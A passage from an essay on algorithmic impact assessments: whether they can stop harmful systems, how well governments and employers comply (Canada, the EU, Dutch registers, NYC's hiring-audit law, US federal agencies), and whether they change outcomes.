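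Governments have compromised in different ways over who can read these records. A British department publishes what it would have to release if it had written a full internal record and somebody requested it under freedom of information law. It marks the remaining fields as exempt and gives a reason, which can be as short as "National security" and which outsiders then can't evaluate. Canadian departments can publish a summary of an expert's peer review instead of the full text. Under the EU AI Act, deployers will send their completed template to a regulator. Amsterdam kept applicants' records private but ran the reporters' tests on them, and the results revealed more about Smart Check than its register entry does.

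A sensible default would be to publish the system's purpose, the groups it affects, its error rates for each group, what happens to people it flags and how they can appeal. Little of this would help a cheat or a competitor. The exact rules and thresholds could stay in a confidential version, with the team's most candid predictions. Someone outside the project team would need to read that version, because otherwise a prediction of ten evictions, for example, would reach only colleagues who already knew about it.

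## Whether an assessment can stop a system

If someone outside the project team reads the confidential prediction of ten evictions, whether the tenants keep their homes depends on what that reader can make the department do. The political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A department that publishes its reasons on a website has explained itself, but it isn't accountable until a minister, a regulator or a court can respond to a bad answer. Metcalf and colleagues point out that people with unequal power fight over who will be accountable to whom.

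### Duties to assess and duties to refrain

A procedural duty requires an organisation to carry out and record an assessment, while a substantive duty limits what the organisation may do afterwards, for example by forbidding it to use a system that would do serious harm.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones. The case concerned a planned ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer. Under the ruling, the Forest Service could approve the resort provided it had properly described what might happen to the deer.

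Most assessments of automated decisions do not require an organisation to abandon a high-risk system. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a description of the risks but sets no level at which the deployer must stop. In Canada, a very high score leads to more safeguards and more senior approval, not a ban. Under the 2023 directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat warned departments that non-compliance could lead to any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, but a department that scores 95% complies if it publishes the result and gets the required approval.

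Substantive duties usually take the form of a list of banned uses. The AI Act's list includes some kinds of social scoring. Canada considered its own list in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), where one proposed example was police action against a person based only on a predicted probability of crime. The review also proposed a general rule that systems should have clear benefits and pose no "undue risks" to clients. A ban on a named use applies whatever an assessment would find, but the general rule requires an assessment because nobody can judge whether a risk is undue without first identifying it.

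### Four things that have to go right

The case for relying on assessments to protect people can be set out like this:

1. Somebody can foresee the harm before the system causes it.
2. The assessor is able and willing to record it.
3. The finding reaches someone with the power to change or stop the system.
4. That person acts on it.
5. So the assessment protects people from the harm.

All four premises have to hold, so small weaknesses in each add up. If each premise held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The four-in-five figure is invented, but the example shows how an assessment can fail more often than not even when each premise usually holds.

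A developer who notices a problem while filling in the assessment form may fix it without needing to report it to anyone. Assessments may do much of their good this way, but it is hard to observe from outside.

### Can anyone foresee the harm?

The developers' tests on old cases had not predicted that the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model would reverse during the live pilot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat accepts that the risks of automated decisions are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development. It suggests reviewing an assessment more often if the system affects many people, its environment changes quickly or it is rated Level III or IV.

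David Collingridge turned this difficulty into a general objection in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that nobody knows what a technology will do while it is still easy to change, and that changing it has become expensive by the time they find out. An assessment before launch therefore takes place when people know least about the system's effects.

The objection applies to how models behave, but much less to the rules that offices attach to them. The Dutch tax authority did not need a pilot to learn that it reclaimed a family's entire benefit over a missing signature, because that was its own policy. A small pilot also eases the dilemma by providing some of the missing knowledge while the system is still easy to stop.

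### Will the assessor write it down?

An assessor can miss a harm through lack of skill, or notice it and choose not to mention it. The Canadian employment department answered the question on equality with a copied paragraph about its backlog, which could be an example of either. Canada also gives unknown risks the lowest score, which doesn't encourage teams to investigate them.

Private companies have stronger reasons to keep quiet. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that companies will adapt any duty to assess to suit their own purposes. Only the people building a system have the expertise and information to assess it, so the law has to leave them some discretion. They will use that discretion while working for a company that wants to make money and avoid being sued.

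The law might require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to consider discriminatory effects. Its lawyers might recommend softer wording than "the model ranks women lower" because such a sentence could turn up in court. A product manager who has promised a customer a launch date might want an assessment that won't delay it. The company could then complete the form with very little information in it, without anyone lying.

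Selbst distinguishes two goals of impact assessment, which are to make developers consider social effects early enough to change the design and to create a record of their choices and tests. Selbst expects the first to succeed only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The second can succeed even when compliance is partial, because regulators can learn from an incomplete record how companies build these systems and then write better rules. Selbst also hopes that assessments will help to slowly change the industry's culture, which would make enforcement less necessary.

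In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers after the 1969 environmental law required them to write impact statements. The agencies had to employ people who understood ecology to write the statements, and those people gained influence over projects, helped by outside groups that could sue over a poor statement. A company that has to produce assessments may likewise hire people who know how to look for harm, but an assessor inside a software company may have no allies who can go to court.

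The case for the record is also weaker than it appears. A company worried about liability will omit whatever would be most useful to a regulator, so a hundred partial records could all lack the same information. Selbst's list of important features includes open-ended questions, which should help. A company can simply answer yes to "Did you test for bias?", but "Which data did you consider and why did you reject the rest?" is harder to answer without revealing something, and the answer may help explain a problem that nobody had thought of when the form was written.

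Selbst accepts that lawmakers may need to skip assessments and regulate directly where the dangers are unusual, as with facial recognition, and he does not treat assessments as "the final word on policy". An assessment law also carries a political risk, because legislators who have passed one may feel they have dealt with the subject, and reformers may not get another chance.

Much of this also applies to public bodies because, although they don't seek profit, their officials avoid blame too. Even a good record mostly helps people who encounter later systems, since it comes too late for the applicants the first system rejected.

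### Does the finding reach anyone with power?

In 2015 the Australian government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. It treated a mismatch as a sign of debt, even though irregular earnings would also produce a mismatch.

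In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that the government could not lawfully base debts on averaged income unless parliament changed the law. The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that the proposal to Cabinet had left this out. The government used the method until 2019 and later had to refund hundreds of thousands of people.

The commission found that officials had warned Scott Morrison, the social services minister, only weeks before the proposal went to Cabinet that the scheme would need new legislation, and that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. A warning can therefore reach someone powerful and still be missing from the document used to make the final decision. It can also get lost lower down, because each layer of management summarises what the layer below reports and has an interest in good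 news. Senior people may also prefer not to hear warnings, because a decision is easier to defend if they did not know about the problem.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for consultation, would require the assistant deputy minister responsible for a programme to approve a summary of how the system is "fair, effective, transparent" and meets the directive's requirements. The department would send the summary to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. An official who had approved the summary could not easily claim later that the risks were a matter for the technical staff.

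### Who can say no?

The last premise is that the person with the power to stop the system will act. That person often commissioned the system, has defended its budget and would have to explain the wasted money if it were stopped. The Dutch government ignored its ombudsman's recommendation, but an Amsterdam politician stopped a pilot, and San José changed the scope of its camera project after a newspaper story. Whether anyone acts depends partly on whether doing nothing would have bad consequences for them, which varies with who has the final say.

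A project team that assesses its own system can quickly drop a bad feature before it hurts anyone, but the team is also the least independent assessor. Its successes are hard to count because teams rarely publish the plans they abandon.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones anyway. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and the company paused the project. Because the board could only advise, its most effective sanction was public resignation, which members could use only once.

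Canada has both outside review and senior approval, and both depend on the impact level. This table shows the 2023 requirements alongside the approvals in the 2024 draft:

| Level | Peer review | Who may decide | Approval in 2023 | Approval in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | At least one expert | The system alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
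| III | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department | Head of the department |
| IV | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025 and strengthened "senior-level accountability", according to Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out how a review should work. The department chooses reviewers with at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work, and gives them perhaps one to three months. The reviewers first check the department's answers to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that require a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself,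 and classify any problems as major or minor.

A major issue often requires substantial changes to the system before launch, but the reviewers can't force the department to make them. The department may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The assistant deputy minister then considers the reviewers' report and the department's response, and the department publishes the report or a summary before launch.

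This gives reviewers some influence over a department that fears embarrassment, but the department still controls who reviews it. The guide covers conflicts of interest, including two departments reviewing each other's work, and strongly recommends using more than one expert. The immigration department's visa-triage assessment is tagged "Peer review" on the Open Government Portal, so at least some departments have been through the process. The tag doesn't show whether reviews have improved anything, and officials and ministers keep the power to stop a system.

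In the EU, the regulator that receives a fundamental rights impact assessment will be able to investigate a system that threatens people's rights, order changes and have it withdrawn. No regulator has yet used an assessment this way, because organisations don't have to produce them yet.

Data protection regulators have more power to stop a system. If a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows a high risk that an organisation can't reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can ban the processing. In July 2022 the Danish regulator banned the town of Helsingør from using Google's Workspace software in its schools until the town had assessed the risks properly. The regulator suspended the ban in September so that the town could fix the problems. The software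 did not make decisions about pupils, but the case shows that a regulator can stop a system because of a poor assessment.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people for possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government stopped using it. Six months later, the Court of Appeal in London ruled on a case Ed Bridges had brought against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition on crowds. The judges found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, and ruled that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling made the force redo this work, but the police later resumed using the technology under new rules.

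Courts can make an organisation obey, but they usually act after people have been exposed to the system, and only if someone sues. Treasury Board approval and consultation under the GDPR both involve an outside authority before launch, but the authority sees a case only if the project team's own assessment requires it. A Canadian team has to score its system at Level IV, and a European organisation has to conclude that it can't reduce the risk. Employment and Social Development Canada rated its benefits model at Level I, where no peer reviewer checks the rating. A stronger arrangement would let an outside body rescore a random sample of low-rated systems.

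### A duty to look for a less discriminatory alternative

Someone who can reject a system may be reluctant to do so if the only alternative is no system at all. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) proposes a "human impact statement" that would compare several designs. The article is from around 2019 (2026 is the date of a reposted copy), and its proposal relied on companies regulating themselves because Katyal saw little prospect of US legislation.

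The statement begins with a substantive commitment to fairness and accountability, modelled on Californian environmental law. The company separates the people responsible for compliance from the programmers, so that nobody marks their own work. It examines both the algorithm and its training data, before and after launch. Before launch, it has six tasks:

- identify the groups the system could affect, by characteristics such as race, gender and national origin;
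- work out how uncertainty and statistical error affect each group;
- study whether the decision would harm any of them;
- look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less, including different data or a different target for the model to predict;
- consider each alternative in enough detail for a reviewer to compare them;
- name the preferred design and explain the choice.

A comparison like this can change what counts as a good result. Suppose the department running the rent supplement has two models. Model A finds 200 incorrect renewals and wrongly flags 8% of tenants with irregular earnings, against 3% of other tenants. Model B finds 190 and wrongly flags 5% and 3% of the same groups. An assessor who looks only at Model A might call the difference regrettable but necessary. If the assessment also covers Model B, a department that prefers Model A has to explain why finding ten more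 incorrect renewals justifies wrongly flagging more tenants with irregular earnings.

The six tasks require a company to look for a less discriminatory design and explain its choice, but the explanation doesn't have to be good, and the company doesn't have to pick the design that discriminates least. The opening commitment is the substantive part, and a company that makes it voluntarily can interpret it leniently.

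Katyal describes a similar gap in the racial impact statements that some American states prepare for criminal justice bills. Legislators can read that a bill will worsen racial disparities and pass it anyway. Arkansas, Wisconsin and Kentucky considered requiring legislators who do this to explain why. For automated decisions, a law could close the gap by requiring an organisation to use the less discriminatory design unless that design performs substantially worse. A regulator would decide what counts as "substantially".

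Katyal acknowledges that the statements could be slow and expensive, and that without a real commitment behind them they could become "a mere procedural tool". Victims may not know that an algorithm has treated them badly, which makes it hard to find anyone to bring a case. Katyal therefore turns to whistleblower protection, since an employee may be the only person who knows both what the assessment includes and what it leaves out.

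### Promising that a human will check

Organisations that find a serious risk often keep the system as it is and promise that a person will review its output. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An assessor may then rate a harm as unlikely on the assumption that an official will catch the system's mistakes.

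In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The evidence suggested that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. Green argues that requiring oversight can make things worse, because it gives an agency the confidence to adopt a faulty system and someone else to blame when the system fails.

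Other studies have found more mixed results. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where a technical fault had caused a scoring tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what they had learned from the call.

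Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. But in one experiment they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. Civil servants in a later experiment did not do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

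Human review can work, but it depends on conditions that an assessor can check. The reviewer needs information that the model didn't supply, enough time to read it, and permission to disagree. The civil servants in the Dutch childcare case saw a high score with no reasons attached, so they had little basis for disagreeing. Review also needs to happen before the decision takes effect. In the rent supplement example, an official checks every flagged file, but only after the payment has stopped, so 200 tenants would go without money they were owed even if the official made no mistakes.

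If the department did the check earlier, it could measure how much protection the officials provide. It could mix files with known answers into their normal workload and count how many of the model's mistakes they correct. If they corrected 30%, 140 of the 200 tenants would still miss a payment, and the assessment should give that number. Green would go further and require agencies to produce such evidence, and get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Until a department has tested its reviewers, the cautious course is to rate the system as if nobody were checking it.

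## Whether assessments are carried out, and how good they are

An organisation complies with a duty to assess if it completes the required assessment, in the required form and on time, even if the assessment is poor. In a good assessment, the assessors describe the system accurately, find the serious effects on people, give evidence for their ratings and propose measures that would reduce the harm. Canada's assessment of its Employment Insurance model was complete, but it answered the question about equality with a paragraph about the backlog.

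Even compliance is hard to measure. The compliance rate is the number of systems with a completed assessment divided by the number that need one. Outsiders can count published assessments, but they usually can't tell how many systems need one, because each organisation decides which of its systems are in scope and rarely announces which are not.

In 2024, the researcher Joanna Redden launched a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, nearly all of them federal. At the time, the Open Government Portal held only around 20 completed assessments, well under a tenth of the number of tools. That proportion isn't the compliance rate, because the directive doesn't cover every such tool. To find the compliance rate, someone would have to check each tool in the register against the directive's conditions.

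### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. A bias audit is narrower than an impact assessment, but researchers have studied this law unusually closely, and the same problems would affect any requirement to carry out assessments.

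*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Other employers may use no such tool, or may have hidden the audit so well that the students missed it. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a breach. When they wrote to the employers,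 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. It described the enforcement as "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17. They also rang the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

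Enforcement by complaint was always likely to work poorly, because rejected candidates seldom know that software rejected them. The department also reviews only published audits, which gives employers a perverse incentive to avoid review by publishing nothing.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). There is a similar gap in the city's oversight of its own agencies, because it relies on them to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

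### Complete audits that prove little

The auditor's main task under Local Law 144 is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though it might breach others.

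For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so the audits didn't all hide unfavourable results. But many were poor evidence of how the tools treat people.

The law allows auditors to use "test data" if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. Practices varied widely, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so an employer could publish impact ratios close to 1 even for a tool that rejected every woman who applied.

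Audits that use data from real applicants have a different weakness, because many people don't state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. The law lets auditors leave these people out of the calculation as long as they report how many they left out.

The effect can be large. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool had rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.53. If it had selected them all, it would have selected 90 of 150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2. There could therefore be serious discrimination against women, or a preference for them, even though the published ratio is 0.8.

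Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. Under the worst assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is unlikely to hold, since the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits that employers present as tests of bias.

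An audit may also contain little data from the employer that publishes it, because auditors can pool data from several companies that use the same tool, even if those companies set different thresholds for rejecting people. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer in question. The EU will face a similar problem when deployers reuse another organisation's assessment.

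Some of these faults were breaches. In 86% of the audits, for example, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the rules required. But an auditor could follow every rule and still produce a misleading result. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

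### Governments that assess their own systems

Many public bodies haven't assessed their systems either, though they have less reason than companies to fear a lawsuit from a rejected candidate. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and got a list of 433 systems, including experiments and systems no longer in use. The organisations said they had not weighed the benefits of more than half of these systems against the risks (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. DutchNews (2024) reports that 120 were in regular use, so the register covered fewer than one in five of those, even if all 22 were among them.

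About two-thirds of the 433 systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and many of those wouldn't need a long assessment. The organisations classed most of their systems as "minimal risk", but van Noordt (2024), presenting the court's findings, points out that they had not done a formal risk assessment first. One organisation had provisionally given its simple systems that label and expected to "reclassify some systems" when it assessed them properly. The court warned that organisations have an incentive to choose the lowest class, since it frees them from most of the requirements.

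For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations also didn't know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because nobody had set any goals. A team can't later assess whether a system's benefits justify its interference with people's rights if nobody knows what the benefits are.

The Dutch register has grown a great deal since then, but the cabinet still considered progress insufficient in August 2025, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2025). A longer register makes systems easier to find, but doesn't prove that they have been assessed well.

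The United States tried a firm deadline. Besides an impact assessment, the 2025 memorandum on "high-impact" AI from the White House budget office, OMB, required testing before use, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what journalists found when they contacted 28 agencies and read the inventories of AI systems that agencies publish:

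| Agency | Situation after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed systems, and took four others out of use or back to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact system, and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
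| State | Retired one system, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed high-impact system |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory and did not reply |

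The deadline had some effect, since Veterans Affairs and Labor both took systems out of use. Reclassification is harder to judge. One of the Energy Department's two systems was Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, which was probably an odd choice for the high-impact list. But an agency can reach full compliance either by finishing its assessments or by shortening the list of systems that need one, and the compliance rate doesn't show which it did.

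The most worrying gap is at Homeland Security, whose agents photograph people and confirm their identity with an app called Mobile Fortify. The department had been through two government shutdowns, but it also had a year's notice, and a March 2024 memorandum had already set much the same requirements. The inventories also don't show how good the assessments are. Veterans Affairs gave 810 answers about its 90 systems, but someone would have to read them to tell whether they are any better than the Canadian paragraph about the backlog.

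### What European organisations assess without a duty

The best evidence on everyday practice in Europe comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency's researchers interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Of these, 26 were providers or deployers of systems that might count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and 12 were outside experts. The systems concerned asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

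None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also tested for bias, but not as part of a regular procedure. One employer had measured bias by gender and age. The results made staff more aware of the problem but led to no new measures or policies.

Some interviewees had informal substitutes for assessments. A company that makes hiring software held quarterly meetings to discuss the assumptions behind its test data. The interviewee thought these amounted to a risk management system, though the company didn't call them that. Such meetings can catch problems, and a company that holds them may be doing better than one that fills in a form, but their quality depends on what the participants happen to think of.

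Those people tended to miss the right most closely connected to their own work. Nobody working on education systems mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security. The provider of software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects at first saw no risk to the right to asylum, but then acknowledged that the software's evidence might influence the decision.

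The measures interviewees took to reduce risks were similarly patchy. They included anonymising training data, testing for bias, training staff and relying heavily on human oversight. It was usually unclear why interviewees had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested that it worked. The bias tests also had practical limits. One hiring-software company used nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity because CVs often omit ethnicity, and admitted that it wasn't a very good one.

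These findings can't show how common good practice is. The sample was small, the agency doesn't claim it is representative, and outsiders can't check the individual cases because participants were guaranteed anonymity. The AI Act's assessment duties did not yet apply, so nobody was breaching them. The agency also advocates these assessments and has helped develop the EU's template. Still, the researchers had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed were probably more confident about their practices than those who refused. If so, the typical organisation may be doing less than the interviews suggest.

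The agency's earlier research, published in 2020, provides a rough comparison. Interviewees then knew about privacy and data protection but had limited awareness of other rights. By 2025, interviewees knew more about discrimination, but this hadn't necessarily led to better assessments.

### Time, skills and help

Pilots give some idea of what it would take to do better. In the Dutch trials of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), public bodies had help from Utrecht University and a team of government IT specialists, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights notes that some still lacked the expertise to carry out such an assessment. A small municipality may not have the lawyer and data scientist that FRAIA calls for.

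In an earlier trial, in 2020, Facebook's Open Loop programme had ten European AI companies try out a draft impact assessment for automated decisions. The companies found it useful for identifying risks, but the organisers concluded that teams needed more specific guidance on what counts as a risk and how to carry out each step. The companies were volunteers and Facebook had a stake in how Europe regulated AI, so the trial is weak evidence that companies would be as diligent under a legal duty. The finding about guidance is more credible, because the Fundamental Rights Agency's interviewees also asked for more specific guidance four years later.

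The Catalan data protection authority published its method with worked use cases that a new team can imitate. The cases are less useful for estimating how long an assessment would take an ordinary team without help from the method's designers.

An experienced facilitator can save time. One expert interviewed by the Fundamental Rights Agency works for a company that helps organisations do these assessments, using either the Dutch instrument or its own simpler model, which covers about 50 rights. The company first asks what the system does and where the client will use it, then drops the rights that can't be relevant. This is sensible, but it gives the facilitator a lot of influence over the result, because a right dropped early will probably not come up again.

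Most of the cost is staff time. If five people hold four three-hour meetings to complete the FRAIA, the meetings take 60 working hours, and legal research and testing add to that. At that rate, an agency with 90 systems would need 5,400 hours for the meetings, or about three people working full-time for a year. Outside estimates vary widely. When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it estimated that a data protection impact assessment would cost about €14,000 for a small project and €149,000 for a large one.

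These sums are small next to the €500,000 Amsterdam spent on Smart Check, but large for a school that wants to try a €2,000 essay-marking program. Templates and shared assessments can reduce the cost for small organisations.

### Why practice is weak

These results have four main explanations: regulators don't enforce the duties, the guidance is unclear, assessors lack the skills, or the duties burden organisations more than they benefit them. The evidence is stronger for some explanations than for others, and each calls for a different remedy.

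Weak enforcement explains a lot in New York. The regulator found one problem where state auditors found 17, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published in 2025. Weak enforcement can't explain what the Fundamental Rights Agency found, because its interviewees had no enforceable duty under the AI Act. Stricter enforcement would also do little to improve audits that follow poor rules, since a fully compliant audit in New York could still contain invented scores.

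Organisations themselves tend to blame unclear guidance. Several of the European interviewees wanted a template or checklist, and one suggested an AI service that would interview the assessors and analyse their answers. But another, who worked in public benefits, complained of "drowning in all the well-meaning guidelines", so adding guidance doesn't always make things clearer. New York's auditors couldn't even agree on how to apply a simple formula. The law compares each group with the most-selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include.

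Clearer rules will help organisations that want to comply, but others benefit from the confusion. One New York employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. A company that doesn't want an audit can make the same argument and publish nothing. To prevent this, lawmakers could require organisations to register every tool they use and justify any claim that a tool is out of scope. The register would also show researchers how many tools are in scope, which they need to know to calculate the compliance rate.

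Lack of skill is the explanation that best fits the European interviews. People who had worked on education software for years didn't think of the right to education, and the threat of inspection wouldn't have changed that. A template that lists the relevant rights would solve part of this problem with little effort. But expertise doesn't guarantee quality, since some of New York's auditors used random numbers even though they were specialists whom employers or vendors had hired to do the audits.

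An honest assessment may cost an organisation more through what it reveals than through paperwork, the usual focus of arguments about cost. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer who ignores Local Law 144 risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer who suspects that its tool is biased may therefore be better off not finding out. Lawmakers could protect companies from liability for the results of a required audit, but this could make it harder for rejected candidates to get compensation.

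Some employers avoid both costs by not using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes this reaction in New York, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Whether applicants gain depends on what replaces the software. If human recruiters do the work instead, applicants may still face bias that nobody measures, because no law requires employers to publish a bias audit of their recruiters.

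Other organisations evidently think an assessment is worth paying for even when nothing obliges them to do one. The expert whose company runs assessments said that many clients ask for a lighter version for systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. Several providers also hoped that the Act would make careless competitors do the same work. Compliance figures can't show whether the duties are worthwhile, because they measure how many forms were completed and not how much harm the forms prevented. Sixty hours of meetings would be worthwhile if they persuaded an office to keep paying its tenants while it checked their files, but not if the office had already decided to stop the payments whatever the team found.

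## Whether assessments change systems and reduce harm

Researchers have looked for four kinds of change that might justify the time an assessment takes: people notice risks they would have missed, they change the system's design, someone decides not to use the system or to use it for fewer purposes, and fewer people are harmed.

It is harder to show that an assessment changed a system than that it helped people notice risks, and harder still to show that it reduced harm, so most of the evidence is about noticing risks. In the rent supplement example, the team might learn that one missed payment can start an eviction. To test whether an assessment helps people notice this, a researcher can compare two lists of risks after an afternoon's work. If the team then decides to keep paying tenants during checks, the researcher needs the plans from before and after. If the department drops the model,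 the researcher has to find out why. To show that fewer tenants lost their homes, the researcher must follow them for a year and estimate what would have happened to them otherwise.

### Noticing more risks

People who volunteer to test an assessment tool usually care about the subject already. Nahar, Yang and colleagues wanted to reach people who don't volunteer, so for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) they spent months observing a technology organisation whose governance team had produced templates, workflows and training. The data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer would use them only if forced to, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

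The researchers then built software that uses a language model to write short, vivid stories about how a user's project could go wrong. In one story, David is the only employee who uses a building's accessible lift. The maintenance software delays the lift's repairs because it gets little use, and David is trapped inside for hours.

In the experiment, 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with them. The researchers randomly gave each person either vivid stories or plain ones of similar length, all written by a language model.

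| Average per person | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm | 0.3 | 1.4 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task, listed nothing and said the field's societal harms were very low. After reading the vivid stories, the participant accepted that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English. The few participants who already championed responsible AI gained little.

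The random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that the right prompt can get reluctant people to think about harms. The gain is about one extra category of harm per person, though, and the researchers didn't check how likely the harms were. A facilitator also sat with each participant, which rarely happens when somebody fills in a form at work.

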